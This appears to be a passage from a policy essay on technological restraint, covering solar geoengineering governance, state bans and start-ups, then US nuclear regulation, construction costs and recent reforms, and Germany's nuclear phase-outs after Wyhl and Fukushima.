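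European politicians have moved towards the advisers' position. The European Parliament opposed deployment in a resolution of October 2025 and called for an EU-wide moratorium. It also wanted the European Commission to negotiate global rules based on non-deployment and to improve Europe's ability to detect secret spraying. According to Erbach, this was still Parliament's position in May 2026. The Council, which represents the member governments, called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. Neither statement is law, and governments give up very little by making them, since no country is promoting large-scale deployment. Europeans disagree more about research. Germany funds none, and the French Academy of Sciences opposes research specifically on these methods because it might make them seem normal, while Britain is one of the main funders.

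### American state bans

Some American states have gone further and passed criminal laws. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, count 133 bills since 2023, in 38 states, to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. SRM360 counted 37 states in late 2026, and its *US proposals to ban solar geoengineering* includes bills that only require people to disclose what they release. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did in 2025. These seem to be the only three, although Erbach reports four enacted bans without naming the states.

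In Florida, violating the ban is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. In Tennessee it is a misdemeanour that can cost up to $10,000 a day, according to SkyLedger's *3 States Have Banned Weather Modification*, a page on an activist website.

Much of the support for these laws comes from people who believe in "chemtrails". Aircraft often leave white trails of condensed water and exhaust, and believers think the government or a hidden organisation is deliberately spraying poisons in some of them. There is no evidence for this, but Poulin cites a 2017 study in which at least 10 percent of Americans considered it completely true, and notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has echoed it. Hester and Segall add that anti-vaccination groups have coordinated campaigns for the bans.

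The academics behind the Non-Use Agreement and people who believe in chemtrails would arrive at similar prohibitions, but the academics want to prevent something that has not happened, while the believers want to stop something they think is already happening overhead. Some legislators share the academics' concern about consent. They object to private or government experiments that could affect weather, farming and property without anyone's agreement, so it would be unfair to attribute every bill to a conspiracy theory.

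Hester and Segall think blanket bans are a poor way to protect it. Many of the bills treat a computer simulation, a small experiment and a huge release of sulphur as the same offence. Some could also criminalise cloud seeding, the release of silver iodide or similar material into clouds to produce rain or snow. Five states that have proposed or enacted bans run cloud-seeding programmes themselves. Hester and Segall would require a permit for any large release and let supervised research continue, since a state that issues permits can also demand monitoring and reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argues more broadly that early bans could remove an option people may need in a climate emergency.

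Most of the bills have failed. SRM360 reports that committees in seven states, including Utah and Wyoming, rejected them after reviews by scientific and environmental councils. Where bills passed, they have so far had little to restrain. Florida requires public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and it set up a website where residents can report suspicious activity in the sky. The state has documented no violations, and its environmental department had received no applications for weather modification in 68 years. These laws therefore fail the first test for a case of restraint, at least for now, because nobody was about to spray anything in Florida. They could still matter later if they deter a university from planning an experiment there.

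### Companies that ignore the norm

Scientists who worry about their reputations have reason to respect a norm against outdoor releases, but entrepreneurs may not. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Baja California without the Mexican government's permission. The company raises money from venture capitalists and sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset some warming. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, but two years later Horton could not tell whether it had.

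Make Sunsets moved to Nevada and California. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information about its activities, and the company disclosed that it had released a total of about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take roughly as much each year as Mount Pinatubo emitted in 1991, which Erbach puts at 17 million tonnes. That is about 170 million times the company's total. Poulin reports that the company was still launching balloons in February 2026.

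American law gives officials few ways to respond. A 1972 act requires people to report weather modification to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency has no power to forbid the activity. Government auditors estimated in February 2026 that 78 percent of initial reports contained at least one error, and found that the reporting forms were not designed for solar geoengineering.

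Researchers and environmentalists have mostly condemned Make Sunsets, and supporters of research complain that it discredits their work. The company has continued anyway because it doesn't depend on their approval. Its balloons have a negligible physical effect, but the launches show that scientists' disapproval does not restrain everyone with the means to attempt geoengineering.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, is a more serious test. It raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million, about as much as the British government is spending on ARIA's whole programme. Poulin reports that it employs about 25 scientists and engineers. It is developing a complete system for stratospheric aerosol injection, including proprietary reflective particles, equipment to release them, and atmospheric monitoring. It is unclear whether the company has tested anything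 outdoors.

In April 2026 Stardust published guiding principles and technical proposals for safety and control. This was a concession to critics who had complained of secrecy, but the company can revise the principles and no outside body enforces them. The Oxford Principles, which a group of academics proposed in 2009, call for regulating geoengineering as a public good, involving the public in decisions, publishing results openly, assessing impacts independently, and putting governance in place before deployment. Stardust's proprietary particles fit poorly with at least the public-good principle.

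Private investment also changes the incentives. Harvard's researchers lost some publications when the university abandoned its experiment, but Stardust's investors would lose their stake if the company abandoned its work. Governments are the only plausible customers for cooling the whole planet, so the investors will probably see a return only if a government decides to deploy. Erbach reports scientists' warnings that such companies may encourage deployment before anyone has assessed it properly. A credible moratorium on deployment would therefore hurt the business even if it still allowed research.

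The norm did not prevent Stardust from raising $75 million, although this is less than one percent of one year's spending on a $10 billion-a-year programme. Disapproval may still have kept away larger investors, but there is no way to know how many. Solar geoengineering has become much easier to discuss since 1999, when Bala felt that it was taboo. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes how more than 250 people from six continents spent three days in Reykjavik in October 2026 discussing how to intervene in the climate. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, ran the summit through a programme on climate emergencies. The programme's director, Joshua Elliott, said the world had passed every reasonable threshold for staying safe by existing methods. Participants remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. They met behind closed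 doors, which may suggest that many still expected disapproval.

### What deployment would cost, and who would pay

AI Impacts considers solar geoengineering a great temptation because it looks very cheap. The group estimates that it would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that by mid-century its benefits would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, or at least $100 for each dollar of direct cost.

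Poulin's cost estimate of $500 million a decade to $2.5 billion a year is probably too low. Erbach puts one degree of cooling at tens of billions a year. Poulin's lowest figure works out to $50 million a year, which is less than Stardust has already raised. It is hard to believe that this would pay for a system that has to keep delivering material to the stratosphere.

The benefit is harder to check. Poulin cites a World Economic Forum estimate that unchecked climate change would cost $3.1 trillion a year by 2050. This falls within AI Impacts' range, but solar geoengineering would be worth that much only if it prevented all of the damage. It might prevent a good part of it. Suppose that damage rises with the square of warming, as economists often assume. Erbach gives 2.4 °C as the warming to expect if countries carry out their current plans, and about 1 °C as the most that aerosols could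 remove. The share of the damage avoided would then be

1 − (1.4 / 2.4)² ≈ 0.66

or about two-thirds. This calculation treats a world that spraying holds at 1.4 °C as though it were the same as a world that had only warmed by 1.4 °C. Critics deny that the two are equivalent. The oceans would go on absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic, and aerosols can't lower temperatures without also changing rainfall. Lazard notes that in some regions climate models disagree even about whether there would be more rain or less.

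A global total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If spraying saved some countries $2 trillion a year and cost others $500 billion through failed monsoons, the total would count it as a success, even though the losers never agreed to it. They would also have trouble claiming compensation, since it would be hard to tell a drought caused by the spraying from one that would have happened anyway.

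Another objection is that stopping could be dangerous. If spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had hidden would return over one or two decades. If it had been hiding 1 °C, temperatures would rise by 0.5 to 1 °C per decade, compared with about 0.35 °C now, and any new emissions would add to this. Ecosystems and farmers would have much less time to adapt. Stopping becomes more dangerous the longer the programme lasts, because more warming is hidden. Supporters sometimes cite the ability to end a failing programme quickly as an advantage, but this holds only in the early years. Erbach suggests that a programme might have to run for about a century even if countries cut emissions ambitiously.

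Supporters do not think these objections are decisive. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a meeting in September 2026 that 25 years of research had found no "showstoppers", according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). For a relatively small programme balanced between the two hemispheres, he said, "the harms appear quantitatively small compared with the benefits". He acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. Much of the disagreement arises because Keith is judging a moderate, well-run programme, while Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues doubt that governments would coordinate well enough to provide one.

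The low price raises the fear that a single country, or even a billionaire, might act alone. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), published by Harvard's climate institute, the Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. According to SRM360, many governments could find tens of billions of dollars a year, but only about ten countries have the aircraft industry and logistics for large-scale deployment, and one that went ahead alone could face sanctions and diplomatic isolation.

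The higher cost also makes it less tempting for a country to act alone. Heninger estimated for AI Impacts that a large country doing so would gain a net $10 billion or so a year. If he had subtracted a cost of at most $10 billion, the gain before costs was at most about $20 billion, and a programme costing $30 billion a year would leave that country worse off. It would do better to share the cost with others, but countries have no institution in which to negotiate such a deal, and the Non-Use Agreement would commit its members not to help create one.

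## Nuclear regulation and construction costs in the United States

The United States never banned nuclear power, and it still has more reactors than any other country, but for over thirty years nobody there began building a new one. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then oversaw civilian nuclear power, projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts mostly blames regulators, who it says kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. Researchers who have studied the costs agree that regulation contributed but disagree about how much.

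### From Bodega Bay to Three Mile Island

In the early 1960s the utility Pacific Gas & Electric dug a pit for a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco and very close to the San Andreas Fault. Local protesters kept raising the question of earthquakes, and AI Impacts attributes the plant's cancellation in 1964 to their protests, but the company withdrew only after the AEC's own regulatory staff concluded that the site was unsuitable. A separate panel of expert advisers had thought the plant could be safe. The cancellation affected a single site, and utilities ordered many more reactors over the next decade.

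The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, gave opponents a more general tool. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. The AEC read this duty narrowly and did not require its licensing boards to consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh environmental harms against benefits for every plant, even when nobody objected. Licensing slowed sharply while the agency rewrote its procedures. The ruling did not prohibit any reactor, and Calvert Cliffs still generates electricity, but reviews became longer and opponents could sue whenever a review looked incomplete.

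The AEC also had to promote the industry it regulated. Congress ended this conflict of interest with a 1974 law that split the agency. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected plants, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. Critics think the split left NRC officials with little reason to reject additional safeguards, because they could expect blame for an accident but no credit for cheap electricity or cleaner air. AI Impacts suggests two possible explanations for the growth of the rules, such incentives and a deliberate strategy by anti-nuclear activists, and does not choose between them.

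Rules that changed during construction were particularly costly. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems. The NRC later required plants to separate and protect their cables. A utility that had not started building could change its drawings, but one with a half-finished plant might have to tear out completed work while paying interest on what it had already built.

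On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building held, and most studies have found no health effects from the small amount of radiation that escaped. But the accident was a warning shot, an event that changes how people see or regulate a whole technology. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to control rooms, training and equipment at both working plants and those under construction. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much.

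Some of this money paid for improvements that utilities should have wanted anyway. The operators at Three Mile Island had not been trained for the situation they faced, and the accident destroyed an almost new reactor. American plants now produce about 90 percent of the electricity they would if they always ran at full power, far more than in the 1970s. Better training and maintenance after the accident probably contributed to this increase.

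### No safe dose, and no fixed stopping point

Many critics trace the NRC's caution to a theory about small doses of radiation. High doses plainly cause cancer. With low doses the effect is very hard to measure because about 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, as the radiation researcher David Brenner explains in WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Regulators deal with this uncertainty through the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level:

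added risk = *k* · *D*

*D* is the dose in rem, a unit of radiation exposure, and *k* is roughly 0.0005 for fatal cancers. The NRC limits doses to 0.1 rem a year for members of the public and 5 rem for workers. According to the model, a year at the public limit raises someone's chance of dying of cancer by about 1 in 20,000, and a year at the workers' limit raises it by 1 in 400.

For about fifty years the NRC has also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already within the limits. The linear model implies that reducing a dose always reduces risk, however low the dose already is, so the model gives no point at which to stop. How far companies must go therefore depends on what is "reasonably" achievable, which the NRC interprets in light of costs and the current state of technology. If one plant installs better shielding, it shows that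 the lower dose is achievable, and an inspector can ask why the next plant does not have the same. Requirements can therefore rise from plant to plant without anyone changing the written rule. Jack Devanney, an engineer whose cost estimates AI Impacts uses, thinks that if reactors became cheaper, regulators would consider it reasonable to spend more on safety, so the savings would go to new safeguards until nuclear power cost as much as its competitors.

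A fixed dollar value on avoided radiation would stop this ratchet, and the NRC has had one for some purposes. In 1975 it adopted a value of $1,000 per person-rem (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people) for judging equipment that reduces a reactor's routine emissions. A filter that prevented 2 person-rem a year for forty years would be worth $80,000, so a company could refuse to spend $200,000 on it. The agency later raised the value, but companies could still refuse equipment that cost more than the benefit calculated this way. So the ratchet has to work mainly through requirements whose costs and benefits nobody compares like this.

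Devanney's argument also explains less of the history than it seems to. The linear model and ALARA mostly concern the small doses that workers and neighbours receive when a plant is running normally. The expensive changes of the 1970s dealt with earthquakes, fires and cooling failures, and with the paperwork to prove that each part met the standard. Believing that no dose is safe may make people more afraid of accidents, which could have influenced these other rules. But even without ALARA, utilities would still have had to move their cables after Browns Ferry. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chairman, wants to abolish ALARA but doesn't expect this to change much at the large reactors already operating. He expects more benefit for companies designing small new ones.

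### How much of the cost was due to regulation

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared the overnight construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. The wider comparison showed that costs had risen far more steeply in the United States than in most other countries, and had fallen in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

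In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus attributes much of the American cost increase to the Three Mile Island accident. About a third of the country's reactors were under construction at the time, and their costs "went through the roof". But these plants differed greatly. The institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* mentions St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Its builders faced the same regulator as the others, so good management evidently made a difference.

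Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected the study's conclusion in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. Their objections included the following:

- **The early reactors were too different.** Costs fell in the 1950s and 1960s for demonstration plants that were often a tenth the size of later ones. This reveals little about plants built after 1970.
- **The good news comes from one country.** South Korea was the only country in the data where costs clearly fell in the modern era. The figures came from its nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them.
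- **Overnight costs leave out interest.** A utility that takes twelve years to build a plant has to pay for the delay.

The last objection is easy to illustrate. Suppose a plant costs *C* before interest, and a utility spends this evenly over *T* years and borrows at an annual rate *r*. When the plant opens, the utility owes about

(*C* / *T*) · ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / *r*

If *C* is $5 billion and *r* is 10 percent, which is less than many utilities paid in the early 1980s, the debt is $6.1 billion after five years and $8.9 billion after twelve. The seven additional years cost $2.8 billion even with no additional work. High interest rates are therefore a rival explanation for the industry's troubles, but they also made regulatory delay more expensive. Koomey and colleagues accept that Three Mile Island raised costs through both new requirements and longer construction.

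They also complained that the data were not public, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download. The objection about South Korea is more serious. If costs rose almost everywhere after 1970, either regulators in many countries made the same mistakes as the NRC or large, complicated plants are hard to build cheaply under any regulator. Even so, the American increase was unusually large, which suggests that something about the United States raised costs further.

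Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, looked for the causes of rising construction costs by examining where the money went. They first found, using data on 107 American plants, that the cost of a plant rose by about 115 percent each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity. For three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant built was the cheapest, so the increase was not due to utilities switching to unfamiliar designs.

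They then divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of workers, and calculated how much each contributed to the increase between 1976 and 1987:

share of account *i* = (*c*ᵢ in 1987 − *c*ᵢ in 1976) / (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

Indirect costs, which include engineering, management, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The reactor model had stayed the same, but building it took many more engineers and supervisors. In 1988, the government database that supplied these figures attributed the increase to multiplying safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, work that crews had to redo, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the resulting low morale. This list, mostly complaints about regulation, records the judgement of people who knew the industry, but nobody measured how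 much each item cost.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure what raised the cost of one part of the plant, the containment building, whose steel and concrete shell keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and similar interference with work on the site, and another 30 percent to research and development. The remaining 40 percent or so came from other problems on site, such as poor morale and missing tools.

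The 30 percent figure covers only the containment building, whose direct cost is 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, so it doesn't measure regulation's share of the whole rise in nuclear costs. Some effects of regulation are also counted in the research category, including the slower work that followed stricter quality standards. Eighty percent of the building's cost increase came after 1987, mainly because a new design needed much thicker steel. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors long before then, so the 30 percent can't explain why they stopped.

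Data on productivity fit the period better. Between the 1970s and recent years, the amount of material that an American construction worker installed per hour fell by about 14 percent. At nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the Three Mile Island accident contributed. But workers interviewed at the time also described much ordinary disorganisation. They were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because crews were in each other's way or waiting for something. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the lost time, which has little to do with safety rules.

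### The orders that stopped before the accident

Regulation may not have been what restrained nuclear power in the United States, because the timing of utilities' decisions makes it doubtful that they would have kept building under lighter rules. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, only a handful in 1975, and none after 1978. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of all American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

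The best explanation for the sudden drop is that demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth fell to around 3 percent after the 1973 oil crisis. At those rates, a utility planning ten years ahead would have expected demand to grow by 97 percent, when it would actually grow by 34 percent. It would then not have needed most of the new plants it had planned, whatever the NRC did. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants in these years, which nuclear regulation can't explain.

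Regulation could still have contributed to the decline. A utility with too many plants on order will cancel the most expensive ones first, and the cost of reactors had been rising since the late 1960s. The Calvert Cliffs ruling and many of the new rules also came before the orders collapsed. Slower growth in demand most likely ended the boom. High costs, which regulation had helped to raise, then probably discouraged utilities from ordering reactors when they needed more capacity again, and by that time they could also burn cheap natural gas. The decline had already begun before the Three Mile Island accident, which made things considerably worse for the plants still under construction.

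### Whether more reactors would have been cheaper

*Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Peter Lang, 2017) used Lovering and colleagues' data to estimate how much countries had lost by building fewer reactors and so gaining less experience. In most countries, costs fell with experience until the late 1960s and then rose. In the United States, they had been falling by about 23 percent with each doubling of capacity. Lang extended the early trends to 2015 and concluded that nuclear power could by then have cost about a tenth of what it did. Part of this gap is the actual rise in costs, and the rest is further savings that he assumed would have continued.

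Koomey's objection to the early data fully applies here. Lang's trend depends on small demonstration reactors and on the "turnkey" plants of the mid-1960s, which manufacturers sold at a fixed price and at a large loss. Falling prices for turnkey plants don't prove that they were becoming cheaper to build. Lang also extends the trend by forty-five years, which is a long time given that it lasted little more than a decade.

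The order of events also counts against the claim that costs stopped falling because too few plants were built. American costs began to rise while utilities were ordering reactors faster than ever, and they kept rising as builders gained experience from completing dozens of plants. Lang can reply that changing rules prevented builders from using what they had learned, since a crew gains less from repeating a job if the drawings are different each time. This is plausible, but it would mean that regulation raised costs by disrupting work and that the number of plants mattered less. His argument applies better to the period after the 1980s, when experienced engineers and welders retired and nobody trained replacements because there was nothing to build.

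### Working through the $16 billion estimate

AI Impacts estimates what expensive reactors cost the United States each year. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity annually, and a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours (MWh). Suppose that 20 percent of this came from new reactors instead of coal, and that under better regulation nuclear electricity cost $20 per MWh less than coal. The saving is

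0.20 × 4,000 TWh = 800 TWh = 800 million MWh

800 million MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year

The first line is fairly safe, although coal supplied only about 20 percent of American electricity in 2022, so the reactors would have to replace all of it. The $20 decides the result. AI Impacts takes it partly from Devanney, who thinks that nuclear electricity could cost $30 per MWh, compared with $50 for coal. As a check, the group starts from a typical estimate of $150 per MWh for a new American reactor, of which construction makes up 80 percent. South Korea builds for about a quarter of the American price. If American construction costs fell by a factor of *n*, nuclear electricity would cost

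150 × (0.2 + 0.8 / *n*)

dollars per MWh. With *n* = 4 this is $60. The table applies other values of *n*, taking coal at $80 and gas at $60 per MWh, so that the row for *n* = 4 reproduces the group's result.

| Construction costs fall by a factor of | Nuclear electricity, per MWh | Yearly saving if it replaces coal | Yearly saving if it replaces gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | $150 | −$56 billion | −$72 billion |
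| 2 | $90 | −$8 billion | −$24 billion |
| 3 | $70 | $8 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $60 | $16 billion | $0 |
| 6 | $50 | $24 billion | $8 billion |

Halving construction costs would be a major achievement, but the United States would still lose money by switching to nuclear power. The $16 billion saving depends on regulatory reform closing the entire cost gap with South Korea, including any part due to wages, management or having a single utility build every plant. It also relies on the unaudited Korean figures. The saving disappears if reactors replace gas, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and gas has been the main alternative in recent decades.

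The case for nuclear power is stronger on health and climate grounds. AI Impacts uses figures of 25 deaths per TWh for coal, mostly from air pollution, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including accidents. At those rates, generating 800 TWh a year would cause 20,000 deaths a year with coal, 2,400 with gas and 24 with nuclear power. At $51 per ton of carbon dioxide, replacing coal with reactors would avoid another $30 billion or so a year in climate damage, and replacing gas would avoid $20 billion.

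However, the death rate for coal is out of date for the United States. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributed an average of 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans to coal plants between 1999 and 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020. Many plants had closed, and others had installed equipment to clean their smoke. Coal plants generated about 770 TWh in 2020, so this was roughly 2 deaths per TWh. An estimate of 20,000 lives a year is therefore reasonable for what reactors could have saved around 2000, but perhaps ten times too high for today. Most of the lives that nuclear power could have saved in the United States were lost decades ago, when the country burned far more coal in dirtier plants.

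### Loosening the rules since 2024

The only reactors that American companies have both started and finished since the 1970s are two at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. The second opened in April 2024, seven years late. Together they cost about $35 billion including finance, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. In 2012 the NRC had given the project a single licence for construction and operation, under procedures reformed partly to avoid the mid-construction changes of the 1970s. But much of the trouble arose on the construction site. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The South Carolina project's owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

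Politicians have nevertheless concentrated on the NRC. The ADVANCE Act, passed with bipartisan support in 2024, reduced licensing fees and created prizes for new reactor technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). In January 2025 the NRC also revised its mission statement to say that it enables civilian nuclear power as well as keeping it safe. This restores a little of the promotional role that Congress removed from the regulator in 1974.

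President Trump went further in May 2025. His executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, required the agency to revise all its regulations by 23 November 2026 and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the NRC normally completes three to six rules a year. By May 2026 it had finalised 5 of the 27 it planned under the order, and Nieh conceded that some would miss the deadline.

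The NRC did finish several important rules before then:

- **Licensing of unconventional designs (March 2026).** Developers can show that a reactor meets safety goals in its own way instead of following detailed prescriptions for water-cooled plants. Congress had asked for this rule in 2019.
- **Test data (October).** Companies can reuse results from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments have tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* notes critics' fear that this would weaken independent review, which the NRC denies.
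- **Contested hearings (November).** When opponents challenge an application, the hearing must now finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complicated the case is. Such hearings often used to take years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).
- **Expert advice (November).** The NRC narrowed the role of its outside committee on reactor safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives February 2027 as the effective date, unless the agency receives significant objections.

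A broader overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight was still a proposal in September. According to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026), Congress passed a law on permits in December that also overhauls the National Environmental Policy Act, the basis of the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

Trump had also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. In July 2026 the agency proposed to keep the model but drop ALARA. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency found that scientific evidence does not support declaring any dose completely safe. Companies would have to take stronger precautions as doses approached the existing limits, but would no longer have to keep reducing doses already well below them. Nieh compares ALARA to a speed limit of 55 with a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable.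 Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, thinks companies would lose their incentive to protect people better than the limits require. In August WXXI News reported that the change could take effect early in 2027.

The NRC has kept the linear model, which predicts that if 100,000 workers each received an additional 0.1 rem a year, there would be 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 5 additional deaths from cancer for each year of exposure. The workers would bear this risk, while the savings would go to companies and their customers. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the size of the savings, and nobody has shown that they are large.

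The NRC is issuing permits faster. It took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27 to approve construction of a reactor in Wyoming by TerraPower, a company developing new designs, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The agency may struggle to maintain this pace because it has been losing experienced staff and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Faster permits also do not prevent construction delays like those at Vogtle.

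Technology companies have begun paying to reopen old reactors because their data centres need a lot of electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 for twenty years, and in 2025 Google made a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that Unit 1 had closed for economic reasons, when about a dozen American reactors shut down because they struggled to compete with cheap gas. The NRC had not forced it to close, and the owner decided to reopen it once it had a customer, eight months before Trump ordered any reforms.

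## Nuclear power decided by governments and voters: Germany, Italy and France

In the United States, reactors became too expensive to build, though there was no national decision to stop building them. In several European countries, governments or voters explicitly decided whether to use nuclear power. France, West Germany and Italy all had commercial reactors by the end of the 1960s and could buy much the same designs. All three also depended on imported oil, whose price roughly quadrupled after the 1973 war in the Middle East. But France now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and Italy has had none since 1990.

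### How a protest at Wyhl reached parliament

In 1973 the state of Baden-Württemberg chose Wyhl, a village on the Rhine near the French border, as the site for a reactor. Local wine growers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and spoil their grapes, but in January 1975, 55 percent of the village's voters agreed to sell the land to the utility. Construction began on 17 February. The next day, several hundred opponents walked onto the site and stopped the machines. Police removed them with water cannon, but a few days later about 28,000 people came to a demonstration, and many stayed. They occupied the site until November and held evening classes there on reactors and energy policy.

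Opponents also went to court. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the building permit because the design had no protection against a burst reactor vessel. A higher court reversed this in 1982, but the state's premier then announced that the plant was not needed yet, and it was never built.

Wyhl encouraged protesters elsewhere, but occupations were harder to repeat once the police expected them. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, crowds fought the police for years, but the plant still opened in 1986. Many activists had meanwhile turned to elections. They helped found the Green Party in 1980, and Deschenes's *Out of phase* describes opposition to nuclear power as one of the party's founding pillars. German elections are proportional, so any party with at least 5 percent of the vote wins seats. The Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 with 5.6 percent. A small party there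 can bargain for a place in government if no large party has a majority.

To govern, the Greens needed a partner that also opposed nuclear power. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and rain deposited some of the radioactive material on southern Germany. Officials gave conflicting advice about milk, vegetables and children playing in sandpits. That August the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power when they governed in the 1970s, resolved to abandon it within ten years. They remained in opposition until 1998, when they formed a government with the Greens.

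### Two phase-outs and an extension

The new government negotiated the end of nuclear power with the companies that owned the reactors. A 2002 law banned new commercial plants and let each existing one produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* describes the remaining lifetimes as a kind of compensation for the companies, which did not have to close their reactors immediately. The government tolerated the risk of running some plants until about 2022.

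In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended these lifetimes by 8 years for older reactors and 14 for newer ones. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension, which had lasted less than five months. She also ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors offline for three months, calling this a moratorium, but none of them restarted.

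Baden-Württemberg, the state that had tried to build a nuclear plant at Wyhl, held an election that month. The Christian Democrats, who had governed the state since 1953, lost power to a coalition of Greens and Social Democrats led by Germany's first Green premier. In June the national parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022. *Green governments* (2020), a study of the change of power in Baden-Württemberg, counts only six closures in 2011, presumably because two of the eight had already been idle for years.

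The accident had revealed no new defect in German reactors, and in May the government's reactor safety commission reported that they were better protected against floods and power failures than the Japanese ones. A separate ethics commission still recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel said that such an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. She may have meant it, but she was also under pressure from voters who had never liked the extension and were now demonstrating against it in large numbers.

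Germany's last three reactors were due to close in December 2022, but the government let them run through the winter because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut the country's gas supply. They closed on 15 April 2023.

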